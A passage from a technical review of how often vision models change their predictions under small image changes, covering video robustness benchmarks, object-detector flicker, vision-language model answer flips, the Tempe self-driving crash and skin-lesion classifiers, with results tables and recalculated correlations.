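where N is the number of anchors, L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the maximum covers every similar frame b within k frames of anchor i. As Djolonga, Yung and colleagues explained in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a classifier gets credit only if it is right on the anchor and all its neighbours. The drop from anchor accuracy to pm-10 accuracy is then the share of anchors that the classifier gets right while getting at least one neighbour wrong. It leaves out flips between two wrong labels and sequences in which only the anchor is wrong.

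The table shows some of the results, in percent:

| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | pm-10 | Drop | YTBB-Robust, anchor | pm-10 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 49.4 | 32.0 | 17.4 | 45.3 | 30.5 | 14.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 15.0 | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, trained on JPEG-compressed images | 68.8 | 53.2 | 15.6 | 62.3 | 45.7 | 16.6 |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on adversarial examples | 54.3 | 40.8 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 43.2 | 10.4 |
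| ResNet-50, fine-tuned on video frames | 80.8 | 65.7 | 15.1 | 91.4 | 82.0 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video frames | 84.8 | 70.2 | 14.6 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 8.2 |

Shankar and colleagues reported median drops of 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. The second figure seems too low, because the median drop in their full YTBB-Robust results is about 15 points, and only three of the 60 networks lost fewer than 11 points.

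The losses are large given how broad the classes are. ImageNet-Vid has 30 classes, such as "monkey" and "lion", which together cover 293 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A network that switches from one species of monkey to another between frames therefore makes no error in this test.

Fine-tuning, or continuing a network's training on new data, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Vid anchors by 13 points but barely changed the drop, which went from 15.0 to 15.1 points. As a share of the correct anchors, the drop became slightly smaller. This result is surprising because the training set contains every frame of 4,000 videos, so the network repeatedly saw neighbouring frames with the same label. On YTBB-Robust, fine-tuning reduced the drop from 13.2 to 9.4 points, even though that network had trained on isolated anchor frames. One possible reason is that YouTube-BoundingBoxes contains far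 more videos, and a network may learn more from many scenes than from many frames of the same scene.

Some frames were difficult for many networks. For each anchor, Shankar and colleagues found the neighbour that the most networks misclassified and tested every network on it. Accuracy still fell substantially, though by less than when they chose the worst neighbour for each network separately. The errors were also spread across many classes. For the fine-tuned ResNet-152, the median per-class drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 14.0 points, close to the overall drop.

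### Why one study found 3% and the other 15 points

The results differ mainly because the two studies counted failures differently. Gu and colleagues averaged over neighbours at a given distance, whereas the pm-10 test counts an anchor as a failure if the classifier fails on any of its roughly 20 neighbours. If the classifier fails on 3% of neighbours, the share of anchors with at least one failure can range from 3% to 60%, depending on how the failures cluster. On YTBB-Robust, the fine-tuned ResNet-50 failed on at least one neighbour for about 10% of the anchors it got right. The anchors in this dataset are a subset of those in the earlier study, and the network had trained on the same frames, so the two results are compatible.

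Much of the remaining difference comes from the training data. Most of the networks in the second study were trained only on ImageNet, while all the models in the first were trained on video frames.

### Unlike frames, compression and blur

Part of the drop could come from frames that differ too much to deserve the same label. Shankar and colleagues checked this by testing their fine-tuned ResNet-152 with and without the human review:

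| Dataset | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, before review | 80.3% | 64.1% | 16.2 points |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, after review | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 points |
| YTBB-Robust, before review | 88.1% | 78.1% | 10.0 points |
| YTBB-Robust, after review | 92.9% | 84.7% | 8.2 points |

The paper gives the accuracy drops after review as 14.4 and 8.9 points, but these figures do not match the accuracies it reports. Based on those accuracies, dissimilar frames and wrong labels accounted for about a tenth of the original drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and nearly a fifth on YTBB-Robust.

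The reviewers rejected only frames with significant movement, so an object in an approved frame could still have shifted by many pixels or turned slightly. Even among the approved frames, errors became more common with distance from the anchor. This suggests that gradual changes in the scene cause many of the errors, since defects in single frames should be equally common at any distance.

Compression could cause such defects. Video files store some frames in full (i-frames) and others as differences from earlier frames (p-frames) or from both earlier and later ones (b-frames), so image quality can vary from frame to frame. For ImageNet-Vid-Robust, Shankar and colleagues removed one type at a time and recalculated the results for the ResNet-152:

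| Frames included | Anchor frames | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,109 | 14.6 points |
| Without i-frames | 1,104 | 14.4 points |
| Without p-frames | 415 | 10.2 points |
| Without b-frames | 699 | 12.2 points |

They called the differences modest and concluded that compression was not a significant cause. However, the drop shrank by nearly a third, from 14.6 to 10.2 points, so the evidence is weaker than that conclusion implies. But removing p-frames also removed more than half of the anchors and left fewer neighbours, which gave classifiers fewer chances to fail. Either change could have made the drop smaller even if compression had no effect.

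The training experiments are better evidence that compression and noise are not the main cause. Shankar and colleagues tested versions of ResNet-50 that were each trained on one kind of degraded image, such as images with JPEG compression, Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. None was clearly more stable on video than the ordinary network. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for the version trained on blurred images and 15.0 for the ordinary one.

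Motion blur is harder to rule out as a cause of the drop. The review removed pairs with a large difference in blur, but slight differences remain, and Gaussian blur imitates motion blur poorly because it spreads equally in all directions. Motion blur is unlikely to explain most of the drop, since a network trained on motion-blurred images did not do notably better than others in a later, much larger comparison.

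### Later scores on the video benchmarks

That comparison came from Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, who tested 204 ImageNet networks, including several with Zhang's blur filters. More accurate networks tend to have a higher pm-10 accuracy, so Taori and colleagues first estimated what a network's anchor accuracy would predict. They fitted a curve β to the results of ordinary networks and defined

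effective robustness = pm-10 accuracy − β(anchor accuracy).

A network with a positive score is more stable on video than ordinary networks of the same accuracy.

Most of the methods intended to make networks more robust had little effect on this score. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy under such alterations, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On video, however, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

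Networks trained on adversarial examples were an exception. Their pm-10 accuracy was higher than predicted from their accuracy on the anchors, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 points on YTBB-Robust. But this training also made them less accurate on the anchors, so the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 still had lower pm-10 accuracy than the ordinary network, by an average of 8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.7 points on YTBB-Robust.

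Of the networks trained on extra data, only a version of EfficientNet-L2 trained with NoisyStudent combined high accuracy with a clear gain in stability. In NoisyStudent, a network learns from another network's labels for 300 million unlabelled images. The EfficientNet-L2 version had an effective robustness of 2.4 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 7.4 points on YTBB-Robust.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, compared this network with CLIP and with a ResNeXt-101 trained on a billion Instagram pictures. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. A separate classifier trained on ImageNet can also use CLIP's internal representation of the picture.

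| Network | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor | pm-10 | YTBB-Robust, anchor | pm-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2, NoisyStudent | 88.0% | 82.1% | 67.7% | 63.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 85.8% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 57.7% |
| CLIP, classifier trained on ImageNet | 89.1% | 77.2% | 68.7% | 63.1% |
| CLIP, class names | 95.3% | 89.2% | 95.2% | 88.5% |

The first two networks had similar accuracies on the anchors, but NoisyStudent's accuracy dropped by 5.9 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.2 points on YTBB-Robust, while ResNeXt's dropped by 13.6 and 11.2 points. Accuracy on the anchors can't explain such a large difference, and neither can the amount of training data, since ResNeXt had more. Taori and colleagues suggested self-training, which means training on labels produced by a network, as a possible cause because it also helps against adversarial examples. This is only a guess, since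 the two networks differ in many other ways.

CLIP's high scores with class names come partly from a mismatch between the labels of YouTube-BoundingBoxes and ImageNet. YouTube-BoundingBoxes has a class for people, but ImageNet has no general category for them. A classifier trained on ImageNet therefore has to combine "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" to get "person", while CLIP can use the word itself.

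The models in the last two rows of the table use the same kind of image representation, but the drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust was 11.9 points with the ImageNet classifier and 6.1 with class names. How a classifier divides its representation into labels can therefore affect stability as much as the representation itself. A classifier with 1,000 narrow categories has more boundaries that a slightly changed picture can cross, and some of those boundaries separate the broad classes in the wrong places.

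CLIP was much less stable on ImageNet-P, where it had to choose among all 1,000 categories. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reported a mean flip rate of 113.7% for a smaller version of CLIP built on ResNet-50, almost twice the ordinary ResNet-50's 58.0%.

More training data also seems to help less on video than on other test sets. Djolonga and colleagues increased the number of images used to pre-train a large ResNet from 1 million to 13 million and trained it ten times as long. The model's errors fell by 20% to 30% on several test sets unlike ImageNet. The improvement was smallest on the YouTube frames, both for single frames and for pm-10. The poor match between the YouTube labels and ImageNet's categories may have limited the benefit of the extra data.

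### Flicker in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names it. Shankar and colleagues tested three detectors on ImageNet-Vid-Robust using mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 100 for the accuracy of the labels and boxes. When the worst neighbouring frame replaced each anchor frame, the score of a Faster R-CNN detector built on ResNet-50 fell from 62.8 to 48.8, and the other two detectors lost 12.5 and 15.7 points.

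The detectors made errors in locating objects as well as in labelling them. When they only had to find the objects, not name them, their scores still fell by 10.6 to 12.4 points. In one pair of frames, a detector recognised a fox in the anchor frame but called it a sheep in a nearby frame. In other pairs, it also misplaced the box around an aeroplane or a motorcycle.

A detector can also miss an object for a frame or two, which engineers call flicker. It reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so a small fall in confidence is enough to make it miss the object. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects on small devices, lists partial occlusion, changing light, motion blur and changes in scale as causes.

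Software that tracks objects from frame to frame can turn a one-frame miss into a gap of several frames if it deletes an object after one missed detection and then requires several new detections before showing it again. Albireo instead keeps the object and predicts its position from its earlier movement. The prediction becomes less certain with each frame, and Albireo removes the object after a set number of misses.

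*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar remedy for labels that flicker between types of traffic sign. Its system stores the recent labels of each tracked sign and locks the most frequent one if the average confidence is high enough. After that, it changes the label only when there is enough contrary evidence. Both methods leave the network's own predictions as unstable as before. If the most frequent label is wrong, locking can also make an intermittent error last.

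### Counting label changes directly

Pm-10 accuracy is based on errors, but some newer studies count label changes between frames. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) did this for networks that label every pixel of drone video. Between consecutive sampled frames, the label changed at 15.7% of pixel positions with SegEarth-OV, 25.4% with SegFormer and 29.5% with a method based on SAM.

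These figures overstate the instability, because the drone moves and the same position in the next frame may show a different part of the ground. To correct for this, the study used the camera's position and the distance to each point to match pixels that showed the same place. For SegEarth-OV, the average rate over five scenes fell from 30.3% to 26.2%, so camera movement explained only about an eighth of the changes. The remaining rate is far higher than the flip probabilities of image classifiers, but labelling single pixels is a different task, and the labels of pixels near a boundary between regions can change easily.

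Matching pixels doesn't help when the scene itself changes. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) analyzes video from a surgical instrument that passes through successive layers of tissue, so a network that never changed its label would be wrong. The study divides the image into 28 sectors and counts label changes per sector per minute. For reference, it calculates the same rate for labels that clinicians assigned to selected frames. It also measures the share of changes from a deeper layer to a shallower one, since the instrument should mostly move deeper.

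Counting label changes per minute also makes the practical effect of a small flip probability easier to see. At 30 frames a second, a 1% flip probability between neighbouring frames means an average of 18 label changes a minute.

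## Flips in systems in use: vision-language models, driving and medical imaging

Vision-language models answer questions about a picture, so a flip in these models is a change of answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues counted flips on four question sets: NaturalBench (everyday photographs), SeedBench (skills such as counting and locating objects), TextVQA (text in photographs) and DocVQA (documents).

They shifted each image cyclically by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels left or right, and padded or cropped it by the same amounts. They also shrank it to 90% of its size and rotated it by 30 degrees in each direction, on a canvas large enough to keep the whole picture. The table gives the results for NaturalBench. "Answers changed" is the flip probability, and "images affected" is the share of images with at least one changed answer.

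| Model | Shifts, answers changed | Shifts, images affected | Rotations, answers changed | Rotations, images affected | Scaling, answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% | 9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5% | 14% | 12% | 21% | 2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 14% | 16% | 27% | 2% |
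| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 11% | 7% | 14% | 2% |

Padding and cropping had almost the same effect as shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on only 560 images, so the small differences between those two models could be due to chance. NaturalBench consists of simple-looking questions that models tend to get wrong, so flips may be rarer on ordinary questions.

On the other three sets, shifts changed 7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about documents, 8% of its answers on SeedBench and 12% on TextVQA. Within SeedBench, shifts affected 31% of the images with questions about counting or reading text, compared with 14% of those with questions about the scene as a whole. Questions about counting or reading text may be more sensitive to the position of the patch grid because a small object or a letter covers few of the patches into which the model divides an image.

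The version of GPT-4o in this test dates from May 2024, and both commercial models are well behind current ones. Two studies tested newer commercial models but used other alterations, so their results can't replace a test of small shifts. Jung and colleagues changed the exposure, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-UQBench*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash with edits such as blur and occlusion.

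### Changes that cancel out in the accuracy score

*Same Answer, Different Representations* tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, with similar changes and recorded whether each flip made the answer better or worse. The flip probabilities in the table are averages over four samples of 3,500 SeedBench images. The counts come from 3,500 images, and the last column is calculated from those counts.

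| Change to the image | Answers changed | Images affected | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% | 694 | 618 | −0.3 points |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% | 725 | 642 | −0.3 points |
| Scaling | 7.9% | 7.9% | 95 | 106 | +0.3 points |
| Scaling and padding | 8.0% | 10.0% | 232 | 181 | −0.7 points |
| Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% | 390 | 262 | −1.8 points |

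The shifts gave 27,944 pairs of answers. About one answer in 16 changed, but accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, because 618 corrections nearly offset 694 new errors. Roughly a quarter of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, which does not affect accuracy.

Wrong answers changed more often than right ones. Shifts made 4.0% of the right answers wrong and corrected 5.8% of the wrong ones, but the numbers of answers spoiled and corrected were close because the model started with many more right answers. Shifts also changed some wrong answers to other wrong answers, so about 10% of the wrong answers changed in total, more than twice the share of right answers.

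The balance also depends on the model's accuracy on the original images. Suppose a model is right on 95% of them, and shifts spoil right answers and correct wrong ones at the same rates as before. Then 3.8% of all answers would change from right to wrong and only 0.3% from wrong to right, so accuracy would fall by 3.5 points. A more accurate model would probably lose a smaller share of its right answers, but it has few wrong ones to correct. Flips therefore affect accuracy scores least when a model makes many mistakes.

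Stronger alterations turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) corrupted images from MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, and averaged the results over several models. At low severity, 1.79% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.05% from wrong to right. At medium severity, the figures were 3.37% and 1.49%. One would expect this if corruption removes details that the model needs, whereas a small cyclic shift keeps them all. The benchmark's "flip rate" counts only changes from right to wrong, so it is lower than the flip probability.

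In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, a second model, Gemma-3-4B, changed 9.7% of its answers under shifts, with 616 changes from right to wrong and 647 from wrong to right. These counts imply an accuracy of 23%, but the paper gives 47% elsewhere, so the split between the two kinds of change is uncertain for this model.

### Changes inside the model

*Same Answer, Different Representations* also measured how far each alteration moved a model's internal representation, as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts moved the representation by 4.1% on average, and rotations by 8.8%. The standard deviation for shifts was 14.8 percentage points, so a few shifts must have moved it much further than average.

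Writing text onto the picture produced the paper's most dramatic examples, in which the representation moved almost as far from the original as that of an unrelated image. That is a separate problem, since a model may read the text as an instruction. The figures for shifts support only the more modest conclusion that the representation usually moves a little even if the answer stays the same.

Rosenfeld and colleagues compared two altered versions of the same image, one that changed the model's answer and one that didn't. On average, the version that changed the answer moved the representation further at every layer. They expected this difference to be largest in the last layers, but for changes to the image it shrank there.

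Some of this movement is harmless, because a representation also encodes where objects are. It is more worrying when the model loses confidence, giving the same answer but with a smaller lead over the second-best one, because a further small change could then flip the answer. Distance alone can't be used to distinguish this from a harmless change of position, so it would help to report the lead as well.

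### Other reasons for a changed answer

Most vision-language models resize an image before processing it, so a 16-pixel shift in the file may be much smaller in the image the model receives. LLaVA-1.5-7B reduces images to 336 × 336 pixels. If the original is 1,024 pixels wide, the maximum Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed, a 16-pixel shift becomes 5.25 pixels and a 4-pixel shift becomes 1.3. This may partly explain why LLaVA had the fewest flips. Because of this resizing, *Same Answer, Different Representations* compares how the perturbations rank across model families, but not their absolute effects.

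In the scaling test, shrinking an image to 90% changed only 2% of LLaVA's answers, probably because the model's own resizing largely undid the change. When Rosenfeld and colleagues added a border to restore the original image size while keeping the content smaller, the figure rose to 5%. *Same Answer, Different Representations* instead uses "scaling" to mean shrinking an image and then returning it to its original size, which mainly removes fine detail.

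Answers can also change because language models often use sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. The same picture and question can then produce two different answers, so Rosenfeld and colleagues switched sampling off.

If sampling stays on, a test needs a baseline from repeated answers to the unaltered image. Wang and colleagues used one to test whether measures of uncertainty rise after an image is altered. They split the answers to each unaltered image into two halves and checked how often uncertainty was higher in one half than in the other. Flip tests could use a similar baseline. If 5% of answers differ between two runs on the same image, a flip probability of 7% after a shift is mostly sampling noise.

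Many of the questions offer a choice such as yes or no, but TextVQA asks for a word or short phrase. Rosenfeld and colleagues ignored differences in capital letters, spaces and final full stops, but two phrases with the same meaning could still count as different answers. This might also contribute to the higher flip probability on TextVQA.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* calculated the probability of each listed option and took the highest, which avoided variation from sampling and wording. But the option chosen this way may not match what the model would write. The largest model in the study, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered only 44.1% of SeedBench questions correctly, compared with 65.7% for the 8B version, and the paper attributes the larger model's low score to the scoring method.

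Rotating an image should change the answers to some questions, such as "Is the squirrel climbing up?" Rosenfeld and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, but many of the other answers changed too. Claude may have sorted some questions incorrectly.

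*Same Answer, Different Representations* examined the same issue using alterations that can't move anything in the picture. On 100 images from another question set, blur changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and JPEG compression 7.4%, while brightness and contrast adjustments changed at most 1.8%. The sample is small, but it shows that the model's answers also flip when the correct answer clearly stays the same.

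### The Tempe crash

Flips can do more damage when other software acts on each new label. The clearest example here comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels that the software gave her and the paths it predicted:

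| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
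| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Objects labelled "other" also had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

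The predictions were also wrong when the label briefly stayed the same. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. If it had labelled her "vehicle" throughout, it would have kept her earlier positions but still assigned her the wrong goal. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

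Uber's software was also designed to hold back braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. In this crash, it recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe, and it had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

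After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions even if its label changes. Like the tracking methods that smooth over flicker in video, this makes label changes less harmful but not rarer. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes a simulation in which Uber ran newer software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the new version correctly identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But that version included many other changes, so the simulation can't show how much keeping the earlier positions helped.

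The crash shows one way unstable labels can cause harm that neither accuracy nor flip probability would measure, because the harm depended on what the rest of the software did after each change. It is not direct evidence about flips in image classifiers, since the changing labels came from radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the readings changed substantially as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. A single crash also cannot show how often such failures happen.

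### Skin-lesion classifiers

In medical imaging, a flip can change the recommended treatment. For *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2021), Young, Fernandez and colleagues trained convolutional networks to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles. The networks performed about as well as dermatologists. These were research models, not in clinical use, but some of the test photographs came from routine care.

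Each network gave a probability of melanoma, and Young and colleagues set the threshold for a positive result so that the network would detect about the same share of melanomas as dermatologists did. On photographs from a remote dermatology service, the threshold was 20.9%. They rotated the images, mirrored them, and changed their brightness and contrast. For 16 of 101 lesions (15.8%), at least one of these changes moved the probability across the threshold. The share ranged from 6.5% to 22% across the test sets.

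Most changes in probability were small, with a median of 1.4 percentage points. A change of that size doesn't affect the result for a lesion with a probability of 80%, but it can turn a negative result into a positive one if the probability was 20%. The number of flips therefore depends on how many lesions have probabilities near the threshold, and moving the threshold would change that number without any change to the network. Because there are only two possible results, one prediction in every flip is right and the other is wrong.

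The networks had seen the same kinds of alteration in training, so Young and colleagues were surprised by how much the predictions changed. They suggested that training can cover only a small fraction of the possible rotations and other changes. Averaging a network's predictions over several altered copies of each image did not improve its ability to separate melanomas from moles, but this doesn't show whether it made the predictions more stable.

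Repeated photographs gave a more realistic test, since clinics often photograph a lesion several times, from different angles and at different magnifications. For 24 of 79 lesions (30%), the network's result depended on which photograph it received. That is about twice the share for the artificial changes, but the comparison is rough because the groups of lesions differed and a change of angle or magnification can be much larger than a small rotation. Some photographs may also have shown the lesion better than others.

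*A benchmark for neural network robustness in skin cancer classification* introduced SAM-P, a skin-lesion counterpart to ImageNet-P that measures how stable predictions are under small image changes, and SAM-C, which tests classifiers on low-quality images. Both start from 319 images of melanomas and moles with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. All four convolutional networks in the study had problems with both benchmarks.

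The image changes that most affect skin-lesion classifiers may differ from those that most affect classifiers of ordinary photographs. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI* varied five optical properties of skin images and estimated how much each contributed to changes in a classifier's melanoma probability. Hue contributed an average of 5.2 percentage points, brightness 3.6 and sharpness 0.4. By contrast, brightness caused the fewest flips for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-P. The difference could arise because colour is important in diagnosing skin lesions, but the result also depends on how strongly the researchers varied each property.

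Vision-language models can also be unstable on medical images. Jung and colleagues simulated the rotation of an imaging detector on questions from GMAI, a medical question set. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answers on 57.3% of 192 questions and Gemma-3-12B on 63.0% of 200. These percentages come from particular pools of questions, so they don't estimate how often the models would change their answers in a clinic.

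## Comparisons across models: does stability follow accuracy?

Several studies have compared many models to test whether stability and accuracy usually go together. Hendrycks and Dietterich made one of the earliest comparisons and concluded that robustness to corruptions and robustness to perturbations "track distinct concepts".

Part of their evidence came from comparing VGG-11 with ResNet-18, which has almost the same error rate on clean photographs (31.0% for VGG-11 and 30.2% for ResNet-18). VGG-11 does clearly worse on corrupted images, with a mean corruption error (mCE) of 93.5% against 84.7%. But its mean flip rate is only two points higher than ResNet-18's, and its mean top-5 distance is three points lower.

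Multiscale networks, by contrast, were more accurate on corrupted images but not noticeably more stable. These networks process an image at several resolutions within each layer, whereas an ordinary network moves gradually from fine detail to the whole picture. The two that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested had mCEs of 73.3% and 73.6%, compared with 76.7% for ResNet-50, although they were slightly less accurate on clean images. The paper gives no flip rates for them.

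The third piece of evidence is stability training, which penalises a network for giving different probabilities to a clean image and a noisy copy of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned ResNet-50 this way with nine combinations of noise strength and penalty. All nine versions had a higher mCE than the original network, and they made no fewer errors even on unfamiliar kinds of noise. The best version's mean flip rate was 57%, down from 58%. This one-point drop is too small to prove much, but the training clearly failed to improve accuracy on corrupted images.

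Hendrycks and Dietterich stressed that both kinds of robustness can improve together, as happened in some of the larger networks.

### The ranking of seven networks

The same paper contains full results for seven networks, which allow a direct test of the claim. Lower values are better throughout the table. The last two columns split the mean flip rate into the six kinds of change that ImageNet-C also includes (two kinds of noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow and brightness) and the four geometric changes that it lacks (translation, rotation, tilt and scaling).

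| Network | Clean error | mCE | Mean flip rate | Mean top-5 distance | Flip rate, six shared changes | Flip rate, four geometric changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% | 112.6% | 112.9% | 120% | 102% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% | 74.9% | 83.9% | 84% | 61% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 72.8% | 87.0% | 77% | 67% |
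| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 66.9% | 78.6% | 77% | 51% |
| VGG-19, batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% | 65.1% | 80.5% | 73% | 52% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 58.0% | 78.3% | 63% | 50% |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the networks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The paper doesn't report any rank correlations, so those given here and for later papers below are new calculations from published tables.

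The rank correlation between mCE and mean flip rate is about 0.96, with only ResNet-18 and VGG-19 changing places. The rank correlation between mCE and mean top-5 distance is about 0.82. The remark about distinct concepts appears in the caption of a chart of top-5 distances, so it is based on the measure that agrees less well with corruption accuracy. For example, batch normalisation improved VGG-19's mCE and flip rate but worsened its top-5 distance.

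Seven networks is a very small sample, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet come last on every score. Without those two, the correlations are 0.90 for flip rate and 0.50 for top-5 distance. With only five networks, a correlation of 0.50 could easily be due to chance.

Corruption accuracy also predicts stability no better than clean accuracy does here. Clean error and mCE both have a rank correlation of 0.96 with mean flip rate. With top-5 distance, the correlation for clean error is 0.89, slightly higher than for mCE.

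Much of the apparent separation arises because the two benchmarks contain different changes. On the six changes they share, the seven networks rank in the same order by errors as by flips, and the correlation between errors and top-5 distance rises to 0.96. On the four geometric changes, the correlation between flip rate and mCE is only 0.82. VGG-11 is worse than ResNet-18 under noise but better under all four geometric changes.

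These results support a narrower claim than the original one. Among ordinary networks, resistance to noise and blur is only partly related to resistance to shifts and rotations, but for a given kind of change, networks that make more errors also change their predictions more often. The VGG networks may have good geometric scores because ResNets downsample some of their shortcut connections with 1 × 1 filters, which can't blur.

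### Accurate models on video

Gu and colleagues studied 24 models trained on video frames and came to a different conclusion. More accurate models kept more of their correct predictions on neighbouring frames, and also under small shifts and changes of colour. They found no such relation for noise and similar distortions.

They also calculated how closely robustness to each artificial change matched robustness on video. In every case, robustness means the share of correct predictions that stay correct after the change.

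| Artificial change | Correlation with robustness on video |
|---|---|
| Small shift | 0.97 |
| Saturation | 0.96 |
| Hue | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.93 |
| Contrast | 0.77 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 |
| Shot noise | 0.59 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.50 |
| JPEG compression | 0.40 |
| Pixelation | −0.10 |

A test with small shifts would therefore have ranked these models in almost the same order as the video test, while a test with pixelated images would not have helped predict that order. Much of ImageNet-C consists of noise, blur, compression and pixelation, so a model with a good ImageNet-C score may still make unstable predictions on video.

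The correlations may make the pattern look more general than it is. Half of the 24 models started from ImageNet weights, and all of these were more accurate than any model trained from scratch. If pretraining also made the models more stable, this difference alone could produce a high correlation, even if accuracy and stability were only weakly related within each group.

Gu and colleagues explained their disagreement with Hendrycks and Dietterich by the choice of score. The relative mCE reflects only the net increase in errors, which is 10 if a change makes 50 right predictions wrong and 40 wrong ones right. Gu and colleagues' score would count all 50 new errors and divide them by the number of predictions that were right at first. This division favours accurate models, because 50 new errors are 10% of 500 right predictions but only about 6% of 900.

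The choice matters just as much for the second video study. Shankar and colleagues plotted each network's accuracy on the anchor frames against its pm-10 accuracy and found a nearly straight line. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both scores largely depend on the same correct predictions. How far stability follows accuracy depends on how one describes the drop in accuracy. The networks below are from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and the last column is pm-10 accuracy divided by anchor accuracy.

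| Network | Anchor accuracy | pm-10 accuracy | Drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fine-tuned on video | 57.3% | 43.6% | 13.7 points | 76% |
| ResNet-152, fine-tuned on video | 84.8% | 70.2% | 14.6 points | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15.0 points | 78% |
| ResNet-50, trained on contrast changes | 38.3% | 23.3% | 15.0 points | 61% |
| VGG-16, fine-tuned on video | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.0 points | 78% |
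| AlexNet | 49.4% | 32.0% | 17.4 points | 65% |

The fine-tuned AlexNet is the most stable of the six models when stability is measured by the size of the drop, and the fine-tuned VGG-16 is nearly the least stable. But VGG-16 keeps a slightly larger share of its correct predictions than AlexNet, and ResNet-152 clearly keeps the largest share. The two versions of ResNet-50 have identical drops, but one keeps 78% of its correct predictions and the other only 61%.

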